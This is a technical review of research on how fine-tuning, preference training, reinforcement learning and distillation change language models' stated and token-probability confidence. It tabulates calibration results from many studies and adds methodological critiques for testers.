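Post-training can change a model's overconfidence by changing its confidence, its accuracy or both:

change in overconfidence = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

Suppose a model's average stated confidence is 80% both before and after fine-tuning, but its accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. Its overconfidence rises from 5 percentage points to 20 because its answers got worse. A tester who reported only that rise would wrongly suggest that training had raised the model's stated confidence.

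Reinforcement learning can also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy without improving the confidence itself. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which measures a probability-based signal, it did so by raising accuracy.

### Running the comparison

The tester needs a copy of the model saved before post-training. The tester should give this copy and the post-trained model the same questions in the same prompt, use the same decoding settings, and mark both sets of answers by the same rule.

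The form of the reply also affects how confident a model appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model on cases where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it replied in words, 27% when the test was whether it would abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. Switching from words to numbers between the tests before and after post-training could therefore look like a large effect of training. The answer being rated should also be in the user's message both times, since chat models state more confidence in answers that appear to be their own.

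The two copies will often answer the same question differently. To isolate the change in confidence, the tester can also ask both copies how confident they are in each answer from one fixed set, such as the earlier copy's answers. Accuracy is then the same for both, so any difference in overconfidence comes from the confidence they state.

Refusals complicate the comparison. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calculates the ECE of stated confidence only on questions that both models attempted, because models with more of this training attempt far more questions. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the questions that the earlier model declined, where the later one may be most overconfident. Testers should also report how many questions each model attempted and the results on the extra questions.

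Using the same questions also reduces the margin of error, because the tester can subtract the two results question by question. In the example, suppose the model states 80% every time, and 17.5% of the questions go from right to wrong while 2.5% go from wrong to right. With 200 questions, the margin on the 15-point rise is about 6 points, compared with about 9 if each copy answered a different set of 200.

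### Base and instruction-tuned models

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, then used a second prompt to ask the model for the probability that this answer was correct.

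The table splits the change for each pair, with all values in percentage points. The changes and overconfidence are calculated from the paper's accuracy and confidence figures.

| Model | Questions | Change in stated confidence | Change in accuracy | Overconfidence, base → tuned | ECE of stated confidence, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | +10.8 | +1.0 | −31.0 → −21.2 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
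| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +8.9 | −0.1 | −12.0 → −3.0 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | +11.6 | −2.7 | −57.8 → −43.5 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | +17.2 | +3.3 | −3.5 → +10.4 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | +6.6 | +0.1 | +25.3 → +31.8 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | +44.3 | +11.8 | −9.5 → +23.0 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | +41.2 | 0.0 | −33.0 → +8.2 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
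| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | +43.6 | +4.3 | −15.9 → +23.4 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | +44.3 | +5.1 | −24.0 → +15.2 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

Stated confidence rose more than accuracy in all nine comparisons. ECE still improved in six of them because the base models had been underconfident in every case except Mistral on MMLU. Llama's stated confidence on ARC-Easy went from 33 points too low to 8 points too high, so its ECE improved greatly even though it had become overconfident. Qwen was still underconfident on all three sets after tuning.

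The ECE of token probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons, for example from 1.2 to 22.3 points for Mistral on MMLU. But in six of the nine, the same training improved the calibration of verbalised confidence.

The base models' stated figures may not reflect their confidence. Qwen's base version answered 85% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly but stated an average confidence of only 27%, perhaps because it failed to follow the request. Released instruction-tuned models have also often had preference training or reinforcement learning, so comparing them with their base models shows the effect of post-training as a whole.

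*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) measured only token probabilities. The models classified sentences from medical abstracts as claims of direct causation, conditional causation, correlation or no relationship. The paper contrasts an ECE of 0.13 for base models with 0.49 after instruction tuning, but the two figures come from different model families, Pythia and Qwen. It also describes the Qwen model as instruction-tuned but labels it "qwen-7b-base".

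The Dolly models are Pythia models with instruction tuning added, so the two can be compared directly. ECE rose from 0.131 to 0.363 for the 7-billion-parameter pair and from 0.149 to 0.564 for the 12-billion pair. Accuracy fell by only one or two points, so nearly all of the increase came from higher confidence. The base models were well calibrated because they spread their probability almost evenly over the four options and were right about a quarter of the time, as random guessing would be.

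### Changes from one epoch to the next

Testing a model only before and after training can miss changes in between. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed six models through ten epochs (passes through the training data) of supervised fine-tuning. The tasks were translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The study used twelve signals based on token probabilities or consistency, and none based on stated confidence.

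The paper used the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 when a signal ranks answers perfectly by quality and 0 when the ranking is random. This ratio measures discrimination, although the paper calls it calibration. The largest drop in the ratio from one epoch to the next was 0.29.

The paper's main result is that fine-tuning worsened the ranking in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and signal, and improved it in 104. This nearly even split may be partly an artefact. Some of the signals, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, measure uncertainty, so a high value means low confidence. The score changes for entropy and average token probability nearly mirror each other, as they would if the researchers had scored entropy as if it were confidence. For BART on reading comprehension, for example, the score rose by 0.626 for probability and fell by 0.638 for entropy.

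Average token probability alone ranked answers better after fine-tuning in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. So the 0.29 figure shows how far a ranking can move in one epoch, but the direction of the change is less certain.

The measured change also depends on which version of the model is used as the baseline. Before fine-tuning, some of the models could not do the task, so their confidence meant little. When the researchers compared the final model with the one after the first epoch, only two of the 110 declines were statistically significant.

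From epoch to epoch, average token probability rose for most outputs, whether or not they improved. For Llama 3.1 on reading comprehension, it rose in 53% of cases, but quality improved in only 8%. Some of the other outputs may not have improved because they were already right. The researchers also found a weak tendency for confidence to be higher on questions that resembled the training data.

To see how stated confidence changes during post-training, testers should save a copy of the model after each epoch and run the full test on every copy. If they choose the final copy by accuracy alone, they may pick one with worse calibration than the copy before it.

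### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Comparing published models can't show which training method changed their confidence, because the models also differ in their data. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of mathematics problems, each with a different method. They used supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions for the first, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers for the second, and on-policy distillation for the third. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities at each step.

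They measured confidence by how strongly the model's next-token probabilities concentrated on a few candidates, and never asked the model to state its confidence. They tested whether this measure could predict, before any reasoning, which problems the model would solve, and whether it could identify the best of many finished solutions. In the table, "majority vote" means the most common answer among all the solutions, and the last column uses only the most confident tenth of them. All figures are averages over four sets of problems.

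| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote (%) | Vote among the most confident tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Before reasoning, the distilled model had the best signal and the reinforcement-learning model had the worst, with an AUROC of 0.320. This is well below chance, so the signal was informative but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.680, the best of the four. Making that correction after seeing the results would be risky, although the AUROC was below 0.5 on all four sets.

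The reinforcement-learning model had the most useful confidence signal after reasoning. Its confidence was similar for right and wrong solutions at first, then diverged once it had settled on an approach. The distilled model ended up more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. The other two methods' lower scores may partly reflect the smaller number of votes, since voting with a random tenth of the solutions would usually do worse than voting with all of them.

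The researchers also used low confidence to stop weak solutions early. This worked best for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and almost as well for the distilled model. When the models used only 30% of their usual tokens, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 18.8% to 26.9% for the fine-tuned model and from 20.8% to 26.5% for the distilled model.

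*Know When You're Wrong* reports a more favourable result for supervised fine-tuning. The paper compares three methods of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.809, and DPO followed a similar pattern. However, the training data included the test tasks themselves and examples in which the model had to evaluate answers. Li and colleagues' model had learned only from solutions, so the two results don't contradict each other. What a model learns from the data about right and wrong answers may affect its confidence as much as the training method does.

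*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how often Tulu 3 gave wrong answers with high token probability at successive stages, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The rate was highest after the last stage, at 3.83%, which was 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% higher than the rate after DPO. But the rate depends on a fixed probability threshold, so a stage that raises the probability of every answer, right or wrong, will push more errors over it. Each stage also used different data and built on the one before, so the increases don't isolate the effect of each method.

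### Preference for confident wording

If the people who compare responses for RLHF tend to reject hedged answers, the reward model will learn to give them lower scores, and training will make hedging less common.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this effect in models from 2023 and earlier. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite. The researchers then used an open-source reward model to score answers about capital cities worded with different degrees of certainty. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

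The preference data behind that reward model showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. So the annotators disfavoured hedged answers but didn't favour emphatic ones. The hedging itself may not have been the reason, because people may hedge more often when their answers are poor.

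A later study, *One Bias After Another* (2026), dealt with that problem by keeping the question and answer the same and changing only the hedging. Every reward model it tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. This is good evidence that reward models penalise uncertainty itself.

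It is weaker evidence about stated percentages. A model can learn to drop "I think" without learning to write 95% instead of 70%, and *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* shows large enough differences between words and numbers that one can't be used to measure the other. Preference training also can't explain every rise in confidence, because the Dolly models became more confident, at least in their token probabilities, after training on instructions and responses alone.

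A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on different sets of preference data, one in which hedged answers were rejected more often than confident ones and one in which both were rejected equally often. If only the first copy then stated higher confidence percentages for the same answers, the preference against hedging would be the likely cause.

### Rewards that count only correctness

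Most benchmarks and many training rewards give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain, this makes guessing the better choice. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that, as expected, refusals often drop sharply after training with such rewards.

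The effect on stated confidence is less obvious, because this kind of reward doesn't depend on the stated figure. Stated confidence may rise because reinforcement learning makes every part of a successful reply more probable. If high confidence figures appear slightly more often beside right answers in the training replies, training could make them more common on all questions, including those the model gets wrong. If the training replies contain no confidence figure, any change in stated confidence must be a side effect.

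*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning with this reward. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model gave almost every answer the same confidence. The paper's measure of overconfidence rose only from 0.312 to 0.362, probably because accuracy also improved. These results are for what the paper calls "predicted confidence", which may not be the same as a stated percentage.

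*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after training that didn't reward good calibration, models' stated confidence clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers. Models whose training did reward good calibration showed the same clustering, so the missing reward can't be the only reason stated confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The internal geometry of confidence

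Another proposed explanation is that a model has information about whether it will be right but doesn't use it when it states its confidence. To test this, researchers look at a model's activations, the thousands of numbers that represent the text at each layer. A linear probe finds a direction in these numbers along which some quantity, such as accuracy, increases. Researchers then compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

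Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, both probes worked fairly well, but the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the probes' directions were almost unrelated.

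Comparing one direction per signal can miss what the two signals share, so Miao and Ungar also compared ten per signal. The average angle between the two groups was 76° to 80°, close to the 79° expected by chance.

The result depends on how researchers find the directions. Miao and Ungar found each one by subtracting the average activation for low confidence or accuracy from the average for high. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They suggest that reasoning disrupts the confidence signal. But their combined prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they took the activations before the model wrote anything. At that point the model may have been preparing to solve the problem, but it had no written reasoning to draw on.

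Miao and Ungar then tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. They steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it was stating its confidence. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 23% at the strongest downward setting, 65% without steering and 99% at the strongest upward setting. Steering changed Qwen's stated confidence much less on some question sets, with a range of only 53% to 64% on TruthfulQA.

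Directions from the base models also worked in the instruction-tuned versions:

| Instruction-tuned model | Strongest downward steering | No steering | Strongest upward steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

Post-training therefore left at least part of the confidence direction in place. It also can't have created the separation between confidence and accuracy in Qwen, because Miao and Ungar found that separation in the base model. The separation could explain why a model fails to correct an inflated confidence figure, but something else must have inflated the figure.

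Finally, they used the accuracy probe to choose how much to steer on each question. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of stated confidence from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These reductions are by factors of about 3.4 to 10.6, whereas the paper reports 4 to 7. They had trained the probe on the model's measured accuracy, and steering made the stated confidence follow the probe. The result shows that the activations contained useful information, but a user with access to them could read the probe directly, without steering.

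Other steering experiments, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), suggest that the model stores a confidence signal next to its answer and retrieves it when asked. Changing the activations at a position just after the answer changed the confidence that the model stated later. Changes one position later, or at the first word of the answer, had no such effect.

Researchers disagree about what that signal represents. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that it reflects commitment to an answer. But in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering along a "commitment" direction moved stated confidence by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 9. Steering downward along a separate confidence direction usually moved it by more than two points. The two studies may use "commitment"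 to mean different things.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflated confidence to a small group of model components that responded little to whether the answer was right. Adjusting the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration. The paper suggests that post-training may have strengthened this tendency, but it studied only instruction-tuned models. Repeating the search in the base versions of those models would show whether the same components inflated confidence before post-training.

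## How the content of fine-tuning data changes confidence

Most fine-tuning data contain questions and answers but no confidence labels. Developers can add them, but fine-tuning changes a model's confidence even without them. The change depends on which facts, languages and kinds of problem the data contain, though most of the evidence concerns token probabilities rather than verbalised confidence.

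### Known and new facts

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows affects its confidence. They measured confidence only from token probabilities, using the probability of the answer's first token for multiple-choice questions and the geometric mean of the token probabilities across the whole answer for open questions.

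The researchers sorted the questions with SliCK, a method Gekhman and colleagues published in 2024. The model answers each question after ten different sets of four solved examples, and its answer is sampled 16 times. The temperature is either 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, or 0.5, which allows some randomness. A question counted as known if every answer at temperature 0 was right, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer at either temperature. They left out the questions in between.

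The experiment used six training sets of equal size, drawn from OpenBookQA, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions. The ratios of unknown to known questions were 5:0, 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 and 0:5. A copy of Llama 3 8B was trained on each set, then tested on other OpenBookQA questions and on two datasets not used in training, ARC-Challenge (harder school science) and MathQA.

Accuracy showed no clear pattern across the six copies, but ECE generally rose with the share of known questions. Even when only one training question in five was known, calibration was worse than after training on unknown questions alone. The researchers found similar results with Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Calibration also worsened in this way whether they adjusted all of Llama 3's parameters or used LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it adjusts only a small added set.

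When Llama 3 trained on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off near step 200 while its confidence kept rising, which opened a gap between the two. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Training on known questions also harmed discrimination. The model trained on them had an average confidence above 85% for both right and wrong answers, and its AUROC at step 600 was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

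### Why confidence keeps rising

When a question is known, meaning the model already ranks the right answer as most probable, training on it can reduce the loss only by making the model more confident. For example, if the right answer is a single token, raising its probability from 90% to 99% lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, although the model would have answered correctly either way. With an unknown question, training first has to move probability away from a wrong answer, so accuracy can rise along with confidence.

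Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, but in their experiment the share of wrong first choices might matter more than whether the facts are new. The model's first choice is always right in the known set, so a model that learns to give its first choice full confidence is well calibrated on that set. In the unknown set, the first choice is always wrong at the start of fine-tuning, so the model learns to give its first choices less confidence.

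"Unknown" may also be a misleading name for some of these questions. A model guessing at random among four options would miss the right one 16 times in a row only about 1% of the time. So for most of the unknown questions, the model probably preferred a wrong option consistently, and in some cases the answer key may have been wrong. Training on invented facts, which no model could have seen before, would help distinguish learning new facts from correcting mistakes.

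Simply removing known questions from the fine-tuning data does not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

### CogCalib

Wang and colleagues instead keep the known questions but limit how much confidence the model gains from them. Their method, CogCalib (for "cognition-aware calibration"), has three steps:

1. The model trains briefly on the task so that it adopts the required answer format.
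2. For each training item, the program calculates the loss on the right answer. If the loss is below a threshold, the item counts as known. The program updates the threshold during training, using separate questions to find the value that best divides the model's right answers from its wrong ones.
3. Known items receive the ordinary loss plus a penalty for high confidence. Unknown items receive only the ordinary loss.

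The researchers tried three penalties, including label smoothing, which trains the model towards a target slightly below 100%, and an entropy penalty, which discourages it from concentrating probability on a few tokens. Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities after training by flattening or sharpening them all by one fitted amount. The table gives ECE in percentage points for Llama 3 8B.

| Training and test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, then temperature scaling | CogCalib, label smoothing | CogCalib, entropy penalty |
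|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Winogrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Winogrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 |

Accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and it usually rose slightly. The paper reports that ECE fell by an average of 65% on these five sets and 57% for Llama 3 8B overall. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, ECE on psychology questions was 23.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 14.8 with label smoothing and 9.5 with the entropy penalty.

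Choosing the right items for the penalty seems to matter, since accuracy fell when the researchers applied it to every item or to a random selection of the same size. The strength of the entropy penalty matters too, although the paper describes the method as robust. In five of six tests at strengths other than the recommended one, ECE was higher than with temperature scaling. The paper's results for Mistral-7B on unfamiliar subjects are identical to those for Llama 2 13B, so one of the two sets must be a copying error.

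These results would apply to verbalised confidence only if the figure a model writes depended on the same internal signal that training had raised. Proskurina and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models and found that the calibration of the internal signal and that of the written figure often changed in opposite directions, which gives reason to doubt this. A tester could settle the question by asking all six copies of Llama 3 how sure they were of the same fixed answers, after first checking that a model trained to reply with an option letter could still reply with a percentage.

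### Languages outside the tuning data

Fine-tuning can also raise confidence on material that the training data don't cover. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three base models on instruction data in widely used languages, then tested them in many others. One test, GlobalMMLU, has the same four-option questions in 42 languages. The other, MMLU-ProX, covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. The researchers measured confidence using the model's token probabilities for each option, rescaled to add up to 100%, and did not ask the model to state its confidence.

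The table shows averages over all GlobalMMLU languages. Each cell gives the values for the base model, the model after ordinary tuning, and the model after tuning with label smoothing, in that order.

| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 32.6 → 37.2 → 37.0 | 5.1 → 31.7 → 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 32.6 → 35.9 → 36.0 | 5.1 → 18.5 → 4.3 |
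| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 35.4 → 37.2 → 37.4 | 4.1 → 5.3 → 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu 3 | 35.4 → 39.1 → 39.4 | 4.1 → 6.6 → 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 43.1 → 43.9 → 43.8 | 2.3 → 7.1 → 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 43.1 → 44.0 → 44.1 | 2.3 → 7.3 → 3.8 |

The paper describes the accuracy gains as marginal or non-existent. That fits Llama on this test, but Gemma gained up to 4.6 points, and its accuracy on MMLU-ProX rose from 13.7% to 25.3% after tuning on OpenHermes. These figures are averages over languages that were in the tuning data and languages that were not. The clearest example of confidence increasing while accuracy stayed the same is Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data.

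Mistral's calibration on MMLU-ProX, however, improved with either set of fine-tuning data, as its ECE fell from 15.0 points to about 13. The effect therefore depends on the model and the test as well as the language.

### Why label smoothing helped

Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the right token and 0% for every other token. Label smoothing takes away a share β of the target and spreads it evenly over all K possible tokens:

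target for the right token = 1 − β + β/K

target for each other token = β/K

With β = 0.1 and four options, the targets are 92.5% for the right option and 2.5% for each of the others. The smoothed loss is lowest when the model's probability for the right option is 92.5% and rises beyond that, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%.

Smoothing also limits the gap between the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. In this example, the loss is lowest when the right option's score is ln(92.5 / 2.5) ≈ 3.6 higher than each wrong option's. Without smoothing, a wider gap always lowers the loss. In instruction tuning, K is the size of the whole vocabulary, so the best gap is wider but still finite.

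Smoothing may have helped in languages that the tuning data left out because a model uses the same output layer for every language. Training that widens the gaps less in English may therefore also widen them less in Yoruba. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that smoothing penalises wide gaps, but they did not test how the effect spreads between languages.

Smoothing lowers confidence regardless of the model's accuracy. After tuning on OpenHermes, the entropy of Gemma's answers was 0.95 without smoothing and 1.67 with it, where 2 would mean an even spread over the four options. Entropy that high is appropriate for a model with 37% accuracy, but a highly accurate model with the same entropy would be underconfident.

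Smoothing might not change the confidence a model states. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 80% and "70" a probability of 10% when someone asks how sure it is. Smoothing might lower the probability of "95" to 60%, but at temperature 0 the model would still write "95". The stated figure would fall only if training made a lower number the most probable. Otherwise, a tester would see a difference only by sampling the figure many times or by weighting the possible figures by their token probabilities.

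### Tracing stated confidence to training texts

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence depends more on training texts about the subject of the question or on texts that are merely about confidence. It is also part of Xia's doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (2026).

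TracVC needs access to a model's training data, so the study mainly used the open OLMo models. The model first answers a question, then gives the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer is correct. A search engine then retrieves ten training texts that share words with the question and answer (content texts) and ten that share words with the confidence request and the stated probability (confidence texts).

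TracVC then estimates the influence of each training text without retraining the model. It calculates the gradients of the loss on the training text and on the test exchange, and uses their cosine similarity as the influence score. If the gradients point in similar directions, a training step on that text would also have made the test exchange more probable.

Finally, the method compares each content text with each confidence text, which gives 100 pairs per question. It then divides the content texts' wins by the confidence texts' wins, so a ratio above 1 means that content texts usually had more influence. The table gives the ratios over five question sets, with pre-training and post-training texts combined. The last column converts each ratio to a share of wins, ignoring ties.

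| Model | Ratio | Pairs won by content texts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

Only the largest of the three models leaned slightly towards confidence texts. The paper suggests that larger models may pick up superficial patterns more easily, but one 13-billion-parameter model is too little evidence for that. The result also depended on how the scores were summarised. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential text was a confidence text from pre-training in more than half of cases, but content texts had a higher average influence.

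The method may not isolate the effect of the stated confidence figure. When Xia and colleagues removed the figure from the test exchange and repeated the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (0.75, 1.17 and 1.41). They interpret this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the scores mainly reflect the question, the answer and the wording of the request. In that case, the scores would reveal little about why the model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.6.

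The study did not measure calibration or retrain any model, so the idea that models learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified is still a hypothesis. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with the confidence texts and one without, and compare their stated confidence in the same answers.

### Inductive problems with probabilistic answers

Most training data for reasoning consist of deductive problems, which have one checkable answer with a training target of 100%. Inductive problems give incomplete evidence, so the right response is often a probability.

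Suppose a tennis player is equally likely to be strong or weak, and strong players win 80% of their matches while weak ones win 40%. After she wins two matches, the chance that she is strong is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 80%. Her chance of winning the next match is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%. A training item containing only "she wins" would leave out the 28% chance that she loses.

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, generated problems of this kind automatically. Their method, Program-based Posterior Training (PPT), makes each training target as follows:

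1. A language model writes a scenario with a few observations and some questions. For example, several teams compete, and the question is where one athlete ranks among 100.
2. A language model translates the scenario into a probabilistic program, which specifies the hidden quantities, such as skill and fatigue, and how they affect the results.
3. A computer runs the program to find which values of the hidden quantities fit the observations. This gives a probability distribution over the possible answers, called the posterior.
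4. The method divides the answer scale from 0 to 100 into small intervals, and each whole number receives the probability of its interval.

The model then learns to match the whole distribution. If pₖ is the target probability for the number k and qₖ is the probability that the model gives it, the loss is:

loss = −Σ pₖ × ln(qₖ)

This is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target's, so excess confidence increases the loss.

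The researchers generated almost 15,000 scenarios with about 60,000 questions on sport, healthcare and general subjects. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on the same scenarios, using either the full posterior distribution or only its mean as the target, and compared the two. For example, if the posterior gives 60 a probability of 20%, 70 a probability of 50% and 80 a probability of 30%, the mean target is 71 with a probability of 100%.

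They also tried an approach that needs less computation, in which the program simulates a scenario from start to finish and the training item records the single resulting answer. The data as a whole still reflects the uncertainty, because similar scenarios lead to different answers in the right proportions. On average, the loss on these samples equals the loss on the full distribution.

The table shows the ECE of Llama's token probabilities on multiple-choice tests not used in training. The averages are calculated from the individual results.

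| Test | Before PPT | Mean as target | Distribution as target | Single simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Teaching | 0.467 | 0.380 | 0.218 | 0.091 |
| Bayesian Teaching, guided | 0.409 | 0.246 | 0.134 | 0.040 |
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.112 | 0.043 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.377 | 0.275 | 0.105 |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.222 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.158 | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
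| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.221 | 0.094 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.136 | 0.100 |

Accuracy improved only slightly with distribution targets (from 60.0% to 61.2% on MMLU, for example), so most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence. Temperature scaling alone did about as well. On the last five tests in the table, it reduced the original model's average ECE from 0.277 to 0.111, compared with 0.121 for PPT with distribution targets. Using both reduced it to 0.091, so PPT improved calibration beyond what temperature scaling achieved alone.

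The quality of the targets depends on programs that a language model wrote, and some targets look wrong. In one of the paper's sample scenarios, a pickleball pair narrowly loses its third doubles match of a hot day, and the target gives the pair a 0% chance of comfortably winning a rematch the next morning in cool, calm conditions. Such a target teaches the model to be certain where it should not be. Human judgements still provide some independent support for the method, because the model's agreement with them on unfamiliar sports scenarios rose from an R² of 0.509 to 0.775 after training.

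### Inductive content or probabilistic targets?

Training with mean targets and with distribution targets used the same scenarios, so the difference in results must come from the targets. Using distributions instead of means accounts for about half of the total reduction in average ECE for Llama, and probably more for Qwen. On MMLU, Qwen's ECE was 0.273 before training, 0.254 with mean targets and 0.180 with distributions.

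The simulated answers support the same explanation. Training on them gave Llama the lowest ECE on five of the seven tests, even though each item has only one answer, as in ordinary training data. This suggests that the data need to preserve uncertainty, but each item doesn't have to state a full distribution. The comparison is not quite even, because simulated items are easy to generate and there were hundreds of times more of them.

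The rest of the improvement has no clear cause. Mean targets also reduced Llama's ECE, possibly because of their inductive content. Alternatively, the model may have learned to spread its probability more widely, since a model can rarely predict the exact whole number in such a target. Training on any hard numerical questions might have the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues' results support training on probabilistic targets, but they do not show that inductive examples are better for calibration than deductive ones, because the study included no deductive problems. Testing this would require deductive problems with the same two kinds of target. Such problems can have probabilistic answers too. For example, if three of ten parcels go by air and someone picks one at random, the stated facts imply a probability of exactly 30% that it goes by air.

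The study also did not measure stated confidence after training. It reports stated confidence only for the original Llama model, with an ECE of 0.084 on MMLU. That is lower than the 0.112 for token probabilities after PPT, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the model's accuracy was only 42.8%, instead of 60.0%, when the prompt format asked for confidence.

PPT could plausibly affect stated confidence, because it trains the model to reply with whole numbers from 0 to 100, the form that many confidence prompts request. However, the training questions are about athletes and patients, not the model's own answers. The benefit would carry over only if the model applied what it learned about uncertain events to the chance that its own answer is right.

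## How to train a model to state calibrated confidence

Fine-tuning often changes stated confidence as a side effect, but developers can also train it directly. Most methods follow roughly the same recipe:

1. Sample several answers from the model to each training question.
2. Mark the answers and estimate how often the model is right.
3. Turn the estimate into a confidence label, such as "60%".
4. Fine-tune the model on the question, an answer and the label.
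5. Test it on new questions, including some on subjects outside the training data.

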